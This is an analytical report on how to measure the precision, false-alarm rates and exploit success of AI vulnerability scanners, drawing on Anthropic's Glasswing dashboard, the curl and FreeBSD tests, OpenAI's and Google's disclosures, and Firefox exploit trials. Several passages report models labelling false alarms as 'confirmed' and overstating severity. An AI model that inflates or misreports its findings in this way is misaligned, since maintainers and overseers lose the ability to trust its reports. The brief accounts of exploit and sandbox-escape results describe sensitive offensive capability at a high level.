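These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. In the gpac project, 4,827 CodeQL warnings came from one misunderstanding, so a reviewer who checked 100 of them would have checked the same misunderstanding 100 times. An auditor should group candidates with a common cause before drawing the sample.

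### Why 2,000 chosen findings can be worth three random ones

This arithmetic works only if the sample is random. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 candidates and 4,000 of them are real, a precision of 40%. The developer sends the 2,000 most convincing for review, and reviewers confirm 1,400. The developer can then report a precision of 70% with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, although the true figure is 30 points lower. An auditor who checked a random sample of 100 would usually get an estimate between 30% and 50%.

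*Missing data as data*, a paper on samples in which people choose whether to take part, gives a formula for how many random cases a biased sample is worth:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Here f is the share of candidates reviewed, and ρ is the correlation between being reviewed and being a real flaw. In the example, f is 0.2 and ρ is about 0.31. The effective sample size is 2.7, so reviewing the 2,000 chosen candidates gives an estimate about as accurate as reviewing three random ones. Reviewing more candidates in the same order would not help much until the developer had worked through most of the list.

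Pollsters face the same problem. In 2021 two surveys estimated how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares their estimates with government records. The larger survey typically had about 25,000 respondents and was off by 37% on average. The smaller one had about 2,700 respondents, chosen by design, and was off by 14%.

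It makes sense to review the most severe findings first, because those flaws do the most harm. But the false-alarm rate among them can't be used as an estimate for the rest of the list. Developers could keep reviewing urgent findings first and also set aside a couple of hundred randomly chosen findings for an auditor.

### Showing a model the flaw and then the patch

A sample of reports cannot show how a model treats sound code. One way to find out is a paired test, which runs the model on the same code before and after a patch. Delaitre and colleagues base their discrimination rate on this comparison. The model is correct if it flags only the flawed version, but it can also flag both versions, clear both, or flag only the patched one.

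Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave this test to 68 language models. Four of the results, on 1,000 pairs of functions in C and C++, were as follows:

| Model | Flags only the flawed version | Flags both | Clears both | Flags only the patched version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% |
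| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% |

Tossing a coin for each function would also get 25% of the pairs right, but it would get another 25% backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the last column from the first. This leaves 22 points for Grok 4.3, 16 for Claude Opus 4.8, between 9 and 10 for the other two, and zero for the coin. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the models tended to give the same answer to both versions, which suggests that they were reacting more to the surrounding code than to the flaw. The F1 score does not reflect this tendency. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the four even though it flagged both versions of 82% of the pairs.

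Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025), the most common error was flagging both versions, at rates of roughly 40% to 95% for plain models and 35% to 50% for most agents, which can take several steps and look things up. *Beyond True or False* (2026) requires correct reasons as well as correct answers, a harder test that fewer than 30% of responses passed on both versions.

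These figures probably understate what current products can do. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt, showed the models one function at a time, and did not measure how well people do on the same pairs. Some flaws are visible only in the code that calls the function, so *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) presents 2,000 pairs with surrounding code that averages about eight times the length of the function. The models in all of these tests are also several releases old.

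When a model reviews patched code, *From SFT to RL* (2026) counts an error only if the model reports the flaw that the patch removed. Any other reported flaw counts as "unknown", because patched code can still contain other flaws.

### AISLE's tests on the FreeBSD flaw

The best-known paired test of this kind concerns one of the flaws in the Mythos announcement. FreeBSD copied a credential from a network message into a 128-byte space that already had 32 bytes in use, without checking that the credential would fit. Because the sender controlled the credential's length, an attacker could overwrite the memory beyond that space and take over the machine. The patch adds the missing check.

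Shortly after the announcement, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the vulnerable function to eight small or cheap models and told them that the length came from the network. All eight found the flaw in a single reply, without any tools. Then a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the smallest models also reported a vulnerability in the patched version. Fort ran six models three times on each version and added the results to the post:

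| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Runs with a false alarm on the patched code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

That makes 18 hits in 18 runs, and 12 false alarms in 18. The most common false alarm was the claim that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length. This is impossible because FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

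Fort had picked out the right function for the models, and finding it among millions of lines is arguably most of the work. Some of the prompts in the post also contained hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior" for the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concedes both points and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do alone, but argues that a good search system would narrow the code down in much the same way.

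Fort's follow-up test used the whole 1,653-line file and added several rounds of automatic triage. It produced only one false alarm about this flaw in 18 runs on patched code, but hits fell to 13 of 18. The two tests used different sets of models, though three models took part in both. Their false alarms fell from 4 of 9 to 1 of 9, and their hits fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. It seems that the triage removed most of the false alarms, and that the larger file or the triage reduced the number of hits. Neither test provides a general false-alarm rate, because both covered only one function. The later scan of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, doesn't provide one either, because Fort examined only the highest-ranked findings.

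Fort founded AISLE, which gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and Fort's reading of the results always favors that view. On that reading, nobody needs Mythos if small models find the flaw, and customers need a system to filter any false alarms those models raise. To Fort's credit, the results, transcripts and scanner are public, so others can check them.

*System Over Model, Tested* describes a run of Fort's scanner with Google's Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw. The scanner produced 157 candidates and passed 30 as valid. The tester read all 30 and found one real defect, unrelated to the flaw, so precision after automatic triage was about 3%.

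The run also missed the flaw altogether, but that turned out to be bad luck, since the model found it in all 17 later runs on the same file. The model's one false alarm on the patched version likewise disappeared in six further runs. An auditor who ran each case once would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both. When the tester added a stage that asks whether an attacker can actually reach the faulty code, the 30 findings shrank to five. (The tester teaches a course on building such systems, so this isn't a disinterested source either.)

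### Five findings in curl, then 45

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, describes a report that arrived on May 6, 2026. Somebody with access to Mythos had run it on curl's 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five vulnerabilities that the model itself had "confirmed". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

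A larger batch arrived on November 5. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl had joined a free-standing Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. The first email listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model the service uses, so these findings shouldn't count toward Mythos's record.

| | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner batch, November |
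|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs at all | 3 | 4 |
| Share accepted as vulnerabilities | 20% | 11% |
| Share that identified any real problem | 40% | 91% |

All five vulnerabilities accepted in November were of low severity. The suggested patch for one of the four outright errors would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

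Stenberg concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he allowed that the model might do better on other software. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry disagree and think the result mostly reflects how secure curl is. Their view has some merit, because other AI tools had already led to 200 or 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and precision falls as flaws become rarer. Also, one success in five has a Wilson interval of 4% to 62%, so even a model with fairly good precision could have produced this result.

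A scan that reports few flaws is weak evidence that few exist. The blog that carries *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, though some may predate the May scan. One, which Anthropic found with the same scanning service, was among the worst in years and could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

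Findings from one heavily tested project can show that a model's own "confirmed" label is unreliable and how much work a batch of reports creates for the people who receive it. But an auditor can't use them to estimate precision for hospital software that nobody has scanned. That would require a random sample of projects as well as of findings.

### Who has the last word

In the November batch, 11% of findings were real if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% were real if any genuine problem in the code counts. Which figure a developer can publish depends largely on who judges the findings.

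An outside firm can apply one set of rules to a whole random sample, including candidates that no maintainer ever received. But it knows less than maintainers do about what the software is supposed to do. It might well have accepted curl's three false alarms in May as real flaws, since spotting them took familiarity with the documentation. The developer also usually pays the firm. For these reasons, the share of findings that an outside firm confirms will tend to be too high.

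Maintainers know their software, and Fort calls their acceptance the metric that matters to AISLE. But they also have reasons to be strict, because each accepted vulnerability means an advisory and more work for everybody who uses the software. Their standards also change. Curl raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities shortly before it judged the November batch, so some of the 36 "ordinary bugs" would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Many maintainers will never reply.

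Auditors could try to avoid both problems by requiring a working exploit. This is the most objective test and the right one for memory errors, but it can make the measured false-alarm rate too high or too low. It excludes real flaws that nobody has yet exploited. It can also let in trivial ones, because a model can show that a program misbehaves under a strange combination of settings that no user would ever choose. Stenberg complains about this, and the November reports included steps to reproduce the problems.

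*PROBE* checked reported bugs in two ways and got very different results. When only bugs that maintainers later fixed counted as correct, no model's precision exceeded 8.1%. But when a panel of AI judges tried to demonstrate the reported bugs by running the code, it confirmed about 85% of those it could decide. The researchers agreed with 93% of the panel's verdicts where both reached one. The maintainers had not seen the reports, so the lack of a fix did not mean they had rejected a bug. Because maintainers keep fixing old bugs for years, the researchers estimate that even a perfect bug finder would have scored only 26% to 47% on the measure based on fixes. A developer that counts every unfixed finding as a false alarm therefore greatly overstates its model's false alarm rate.

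It is sensible to ask two questions about each sampled finding and publish both rates. Outside reviewers should decide whether the code behaves as the report describes, preferably by reproducing the behavior. The maintainer should decide whether that behavior is a vulnerability. If no maintainer answers, the developer should publish the outside reviewers' opinion and attribute it to them. Maintainers don't have unlimited discretion. Stenberg would like to dismiss many low-severity reports, but the public CVE program, which gives each known vulnerability an identifying number, has an appeals process, and if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability, someone else can.

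## What companies publish voluntarily, and what is missing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run tools that look for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic comes closest of the three to publishing the minimum reporting set. Since May 2026, a public dashboard has tracked the findings of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, from the possible flaws the model first flags to the maintainers' patches. Glasswing is therefore the best available test of what a company will disclose voluntarily.

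### April: 198 severity ratings

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the main human check it reported was a contractor review of 198 of the model's severity ratings. The contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings and were within one level on another 9%. Schneier and Lie called this check incomplete. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

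Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that the "thousands" were an extrapolation from 198 reviews. The bigger problems are that the sample wasn't random and that it measured agreement about severity, not false alarms. A random sample of that size would have given the 89% a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points.

The launch post gave one result that looks like a false-alarm rate. Anthropic had sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. By the rule of three, that would put the false-alarm share of similar reports below about 3%. But the model was not Mythos, and the bugs were memory errors, which a tool can confirm before anyone sends a report. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, says the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's 244-page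 system card for Mythos (its formal report on the model's tests and risks) omits a list of CVEs, the spread of severities, a disclosure timeline and a false-alarm rate.

### May: the first precision figure

On May 22 Anthropic published much better numbers. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had collected 23,019 candidates. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked some of those that the model rated high or critical:

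| Candidates the model rated high or critical | Count | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,202 | |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and still high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Anthropic then projected that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code, even if the model found nothing more. The calculation is simple:

6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 = 3,873

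The projection assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed candidates are as likely to be serious as the 1,752 reviewed ones. The reviewed candidates weren't a random sample, so the projection could be off by more than the 150 or so flaws that a random sample's margin of error, about 2 points, would imply. If only half as many of the unreviewed candidates turned out to be serious as projected, the total would be about 2,500. Only the count of 1,094 that reviewers had already confirmed doesn't depend on the assumption.

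At launch, reviewers gave a different rating from the model's in only 11% of the 198 reports. In May, they moved 31% of the real flaws (493 of 1,587) from high or critical to a lower rating. The two groups of reports may have had different mixes of severity, but a gap that large suggests that the first 198 were not typical.

Outside firms reviewed very few of the milder candidates, which made up almost three quarters of the total. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that the firms reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Subtracting the serious candidates leaves roughly 150 reviewed out of 16,817 milder ones. Treating 90.8% as the precision for all candidates would therefore mean relying on a check of under 1% of the milder ones.

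Anthropic also reported in its update that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. This is the largest number in the announcement and has the least supporting evidence, because Anthropic did not say how many candidates were reviewed or rejected. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gave no figure for either rate.

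### What "post-triage" leaves out

Anthropic based its projection on what it called "post-triage true-positive rates". These rates exclude candidates that reviewers had not finished judging. They also exclude the maintainers' opinions, since the reviewers work for the outside firms.

The published counts may also leave out some of the model's failed guesses. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or hypothesis as a candidate. But the model tests its own suspicions as it works, and the definition doesn't make clear whether a suspicion counts if the model raised and dropped it within the same run. A second copy of the model may also have judged a report before any human did, as in the procedure Carlini and colleagues describe.

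Developers may decide not to fix a valid finding. Anthropic counts these "won't fix" findings as true positives and gives two typical reasons for them. The flaw may lie outside the project's threat model (the set of attacks it tries to resist), or it may affect code that isn't normally reachable. For example, a video converter might crash when its owner puts nonsense in its settings file. A firm that reproduces the crash will confirm the bug, but the developers may reasonably leave it unfixed because owners can only crash their own converters this way.

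### November: from candidate to patch

The newest version of the dashboard is dated November 2. Setting it beside the May version shows where findings get stuck:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
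| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Precision among reviewed findings rose from 90.8% to 94.2%. If the totals are cumulative, the firms confirmed 4,283 of the 4,476 findings they reviewed in between, or 95.7%. Better models or an easier mix of findings could explain the improvement. The November totals pool Mythos Preview with later Mythos-class models and other Claude models, so readers can't tell whether any one model improved.

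Multiplying 37,966 candidates by 94.2% gives about 35,800 real flaws, but this estimate is unreliable while 83% of the candidates are unreviewed. The November totals cover all severities, so they can't be used directly in the May projection.

The number of unreviewed candidates has grown by half, from 21,119 to 31,590. In June, Patrick Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at the pace so far. Since then, Anthropic has added about four candidates for every report it has sent. The company acknowledges the cause in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), where it describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

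Outside firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic has reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers through that process. Some of the other 4,147 will be duplicates, flaws that others had already reported, or findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers directly. The rest are presumably real flaws that Anthropic and its contractors know about and the maintainers don't. Anthropic acknowledges "many" such bugs and blames limited capacity but gives no number.

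Most of the reports that maintainers receive, 63% in November, are sent without review by the outside firms. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that humans validated every report, and promised to announce any loosening of that rule in advance. The May update says the 1,129 unreviewed reports were sent at maintainers' request. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sent curl its 45 reports, also sends unreviewed findings only to projects that sign up, and Anthropic announced the service publicly. But the November dashboard describes direct reports as a general route that is "also" used when maintainers ask for it. That wording implies there is another reason for skipping review, but the dashboard doesn't give one. It does label these reports "May contain false positives".

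Patches now exist for 12% of reported flaws, up from 6% in May. In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number: the usual 90 days for a fix had barely begun, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the model was adding to the workload of people who already had too much to do. The first explanation is much weaker now. Anthropic also wrote that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of 530 had been patched by then, so the average can hardly have included the slow ones.

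Findings can be real even if few of them are patched. A low share of patches may partly reflect how many findings Anthropic sends at once. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), an analysis on the German site KIberblick, reports an 80% fix rate for the site's own AI-assisted search, which sent 120 findings to 15 projects after double-checking each one. The sample is small and self-reported by someone with a method to promote, but it's plausible that maintainers patch faster when they receive eight well-checked reports than dozens of unchecked ones.

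### VulnCheck's cross-check

Anthropic publishes dashboard totals and a ledger with one line for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Most lines reveal little until the disclosure deadline has passed, but anyone can count them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in its posts. The company therefore has a reason to criticize free data from a famous rival source, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

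Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ledger with the dashboard on September 8. Anthropic was then claiming 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share of ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 77% |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 7% |
| Fixed | 202 | 7% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 9% |
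| Duplicate | 2 | under 0.1% |

Garrity questioned the 91.4% true positive rate that Anthropic claimed at the time because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones, but this inference doesn't work. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 findings and correctly confirm 914. If Anthropic later withdraws 60 of those and maintainers have so far fixed 50, withdrawals outnumber fixes, but more than 800 confirmed findings are still unresolved. In the real ledger, 84% of entries were unresolved. Comparing only the resolved entries is also biased against the model, because a maintainer can reject a bad report in an hour, while a patch for a good one takes weeks.

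Not all withdrawn entries are false alarms. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts the finding, when someone else had already reported the flaw, or when an edit to the description gives the finding a new entry. By November there were 419 withdrawals. In the worst case, where every one was a false alarm that an outside firm had wrongly confirmed, precision among reviewed findings would fall from 94.2% to 87.7%, which would matter but would still be a good result.

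Garrity returned to the subject on November 9, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), after duplicates had jumped from 2 to more than 1,650. The ledger labels a finding "duplicate" when Anthropic itself reported the same flaw twice, and "withdrawn" when the finding matches someone else's earlier report. Garrity instead took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic withheld them. The large number of duplicates is still embarrassing, because maintainers had to read reports of the same flaw more than once.

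It probably has little bearing on the 94.2%. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers by October 8. The November dashboard, after Anthropic had removed duplicates, put that number at 3,225. The drop is about the size of the whole duplicate pile, so most of the duplicates seem to have come from the direct route, which the 94.2% doesn't cover. (Poireault describes the 5,276 ledger entries that are neither duplicate nor withdrawn as "validated", which is too generous for the same reason.)

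VulnCheck's complaint that Anthropic's totals don't match is better supported. In September the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The separate list of CVEs had 70 entries where the ledger had 82, and the list of advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub had 49 where the ledger had 77. Infrequent bulk updates and undisclosed identifiers might explain some of these differences. In November the gap between patched and fixed findings was wider, at 629 against 217. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so outsiders can only guess how the two differ.

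The number of new fixes depends heavily on which figure is used. Garrity wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes in two months, but the dashboard showed 208 more. Cornelißen compared both sets of numbers and reached a similar view, that VulnCheck had copied the figures correctly but interpreted some of them in the least favorable way. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article came out. A sentence from the company clarifying the word "fixed" might have settled the question.

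VulnCheck has also counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity treats this as evidence that the danger was overstated. It's weak evidence, because maintainers are told first so that they can fix flaws before attackers hear of them. If that works, even dangerous flaws will rarely be exploited.

### Maintainers rate the flaws as less severe

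The most useful result in the September analysis is that Claude rated findings as more severe than the maintainers did. Among findings that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. The outside firms in the May figures were more lenient and kept 69% of the real flaws at high or critical.

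If every flaw were rated by the maintainers' standard, Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws would fall to about 3,150 at most. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the flaws maintainers had already rated resemble the rest, and Garrity doesn't state how many findings had both ratings. If only a hundred or so did, the percentages could easily be off by ten points.

Maintainers know their software better but have reasons to be strict, so neither side's rating is definitive. Garrity suspects that Anthropic gives the model a generic instruction for judging severity. This is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't publish the inputs to its ratings. The usual method, CVSS, builds a score from answers to fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs a password. With those answers, a reader could see whether the model and the maintainer disagreed about the facts or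 only about how much they mattered.

### Reasons for withholding, and Schneier's complaint

In May, as in April, Anthropic said it was withholding details because attackers could use them. It explained that the industry normally waits 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to install the fix. Disclosed flaws are therefore a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. For now it publishes selected examples and totals, and it has promised much more detail once patches are widely installed.

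In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a post of June 8, Schneier (2026) found it weird that almost none of the flaws had patches, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data that I don’t understand", and called it a big problem that Anthropic just says "trust us". Anthropic had published reasons for the low number of patches two weeks earlier, so it was not that mysterious. Schneier also declared it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. As one reader replied, this is a strong claim, because Schneier had just complained of not having the data.

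The complaint about trust is stronger. Anthropic's reason for secrecy applies to the details of unpatched flaws, but not to totals, such as how many candidates a random check would reject, which would help no attacker. The obstacle to publishing such totals is labor, and not much is needed. Outside firms reviewed 4,476 findings between May and November. If Anthropic had chosen 200 of those at random, under 5% of the work, it could have published an estimate for all the candidates.

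Anthropic has also missed its own publication deadlines. In June Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, Anthropic acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity findings are overdue but doesn't say how many. Maintainers of the affected software get another 30 days, after which Anthropic intends to publish. Reluctance to publish an unpatched critical flaw is understandable. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic will shorten the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because different models increasingly find the same flaw and it no longer expects one to stay private for three months. But the shorter deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, so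 they will do little to make the direct route more transparent.

### Which April criticisms the later data answered

The later data at least partly address several of the April complaints. There is now a list of CVEs, and readers can filter the dashboard by severity and by who assessed that severity. The evidence is no longer based on 198 ratings. Anthropic also corrected one of the omissions that Garrity pointed out in June. The FreeBSD flaw from the Mythos announcement, which was then missing from the ledger, now appears in the dashboard's list.

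The central question in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* was how often the model mistakenly flags code as vulnerable. Anthropic has answered it for findings that people chose to review. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of those 6,376 findings, which is better than Schneier and Lie feared. Reviewers could not have confirmed so many if hundreds of real flaws had been lost among thousands of false alarms, unless somebody had sorted the findings very well beforehand. The false-alarm rate for the unfiltered output is still unknown. Anthropic has also published nothing that shows whether the model does worse on specialist software, such as the code in hospital devices, and the open-source projects on the dashboard are a poor guide to how it performs there.

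### OpenAI gives changes without levels

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is Codex Security, an agent developed from Aardvark that scans customers' code. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that during the trial, false positive rates fell by more than 50%, findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90%, and in one case "noise" fell by 84%.

None of these figures comes with a starting value. A false-alarm share that falls from 80% to 39% has more than halved, and so has one that falls from 10% to 4%. If each check takes four hours, the first drop cuts checking time per real flaw from 20 hours to less than 7, though the customer still has many false alarms to read. The second cuts it from 4.4 hours to 4.2, which a customer would barely notice. The 84% comes from a single case that OpenAI picked. The severity figure is interesting mainly because it suggests that OpenAI's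 models, like Anthropic's, tended to exaggerate severity.

ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* reports that in 30 days OpenAI's Codex Security agent examined more than 1.2 million commits, which are individual changes to code, and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity vulnerabilities. According to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*, 14 of the issues had received CVE numbers. Concluding from 14 out of 11,353 that almost everything was a false alarm would repeat VulnCheck's mistake, because CVE numbers take time and companies that fix flaws in their own private code often don't need them. The counts don't show how many findings anyone confirmed.

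OpenAI has since put Codex Security into Daybreak, a larger cybersecurity program. Patch Day Alert's blog post *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own* points out that OpenAI published no precision, recall or false-positive rate at launch, and that the statistics in circulation were for earlier products. On the program's page, OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidized access over six months, which is a measure of spending rather than performance.

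OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) is a more promising source of data. In this part of Daybreak, a partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers review the AI's findings in open-source software so that maintainers don't have to sort through them. The engineers must therefore know what share of the findings they reject, and OpenAI could publish that share without revealing any flaws.

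### Google describes its tools and counts its successes

Google's security division Mandiant has a tool that passes code through a chain of AI agents. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* summarizes Google's account of it. In its first ten months, the tool searched tens of millions of lines of code and reported tens of thousands of possible flaws. These led to 12 CVEs, with another dozen expected. In one investigation into stolen code, the tool found over 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days.

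The word "verified" is welcome, and finding a hundred serious flaws in two days would be valuable to any company whose code had just been stolen. But the account doesn't include the number of candidate flaws from those two days or how many of the tens of thousands of findings were confirmed.

Google's *From finding to fixing* warns that purely agentic scanners often produce reports with a high rate of false positives. To reduce them, Google pairs CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches, with OSS-Fuzz, its long-running service that feeds random input to open-source programs. A crash from OSS-Fuzz is good evidence of a real fault before the AI gets involved. For Google Cloud's business customers, CodeMender tries to prove a vulnerability by simulating an exploit. Both are sensible ways to cut false positives, but they will miss some flaws that don't cause a crash or are hard to exploit.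 Google's announcements don't give the false-positive rate before or after these measures.

### The three companies side by side

The table compares these disclosures with the minimum reporting set. A dash means we found no such figure in the company's announcements of these tools. The table excludes results from separate tests of the underlying models' attack skills.

| Figure | Anthropic (Glasswing) | OpenAI (Aardvark, Codex Security) | Google (Mandiant's tool, CodeMender) |
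|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates reviewed | 17%, with severe ones first | – | – |
| Precision of raw output | 94.2% of reviewed findings, not a random sample | False positives down by more than half, from an unknown level | – |
| Precision after triage, by maintainers' verdicts | – | – | – |
| False-positive rate on sound code | – | – | – |
| Recall on known flaws | – | 92%, combined with planted flaws | – |
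| Recall on planted flaws | – | Part of the same 92% | – |
| Share of duplicates | 1,654 of 7,349 ledger entries | – | – |
| Severity, with the assessor named | Separate ratings by model, firm and maintainer | 792 critical and 10,561 high, assessor not named | Over 100 high-severity flaws in one investigation |
| Exploit success rate | 181 working Firefox exploits, without an exact number of attempts | – | – |
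| Human hours and computing cost per flaw | Under $20,000 of computing for several dozen OpenBSD findings, no hours | – | – |

Anthropic's column is the fullest, and Anthropic has also taken the most criticism over its numbers. VulnCheck could find mismatched totals only because Anthropic had provided thousands of ledger entries to count. Nobody could run the same check on OpenAI or Google with the figures above. A company considering only its commercial interests might well conclude that it is safer to publish a few large counts and a percentage improvement.

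Some of the empty rows would be easier to fill than others. Microsoft has published recall on both known and planted flaws for its own system, so those tests are feasible. Anthropic cites a score of over 85% for language models on CyberGym, but that benchmark doesn't measure recall. To fill the row on maintainers' verdicts, Anthropic would need to sort the 3,635 acknowledgments it already has into accepted, rejected and undecided. Its 629 patched flaws also provide pairs of flawed and repaired code, which it could use to measure how often its newest model still reports a flaw after the patch.

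## Measuring attack success and the performance of safeguards

Regulators need the row on exploit success most, and only Anthropic, of the three companies, had a result to enter there. Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits, a count that means little without the test conditions.

### What the 181 Firefox exploits measured

The test grew out of a project with Mozilla, which develops Firefox. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser, 14 of them high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The model was much worse at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues got only two working exploits from it in several hundred attempts, but they got 181 from Mythos Preview on the same task.

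*Firefox 147*, a summary of the test as Anthropic's system card describes it, gives the exact number of attempts as 250. The success rates were therefore 72.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for Opus 4.6. According to the summary, each model received crashes in 50 categories, all of which Opus 4.6 had already discovered, and had to turn them into an exploit that ran code of the model's choosing. The test targeted Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages, without the browser's sandbox and other defenses. In a real browser, the sandbox confines what a web page does, so an attacker who takes over the engine still has to break out of the sandbox to reach the user's files.

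The 72.4% figure is Mythos Preview's chance of completing one stage of an attack on somebody who visits a malicious page, starting from a known crash, not its chance of taking over that person's laptop. The comparison between the two models is much more reliable than the rate itself, because both worked under the same conditions and luck can't explain a jump from 2 to 181.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. This one success shows that the model can get through these defenses, but not how often it does.

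The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In 29 further attempts on Firefox, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on. This is a serious step towards a working exploit. Counting these attempts as successes would raise the rate from 72% to 84%.

A second test in the same post produced a far lower rate for the same model. Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in outside data) in about a thousand open-source projects. It runs the model once on each entry point and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets, or about 0.14% of the entry points. In this test the model had to find a flaw before it could exploit one, and many of the entry points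 may not have had one worth exploiting. Ten is still a big advance, because Opus 4.6 never got past level 3. A company could quote either 72% or 0.14% for the same model, depending on whether it wanted to alarm people or reassure them.

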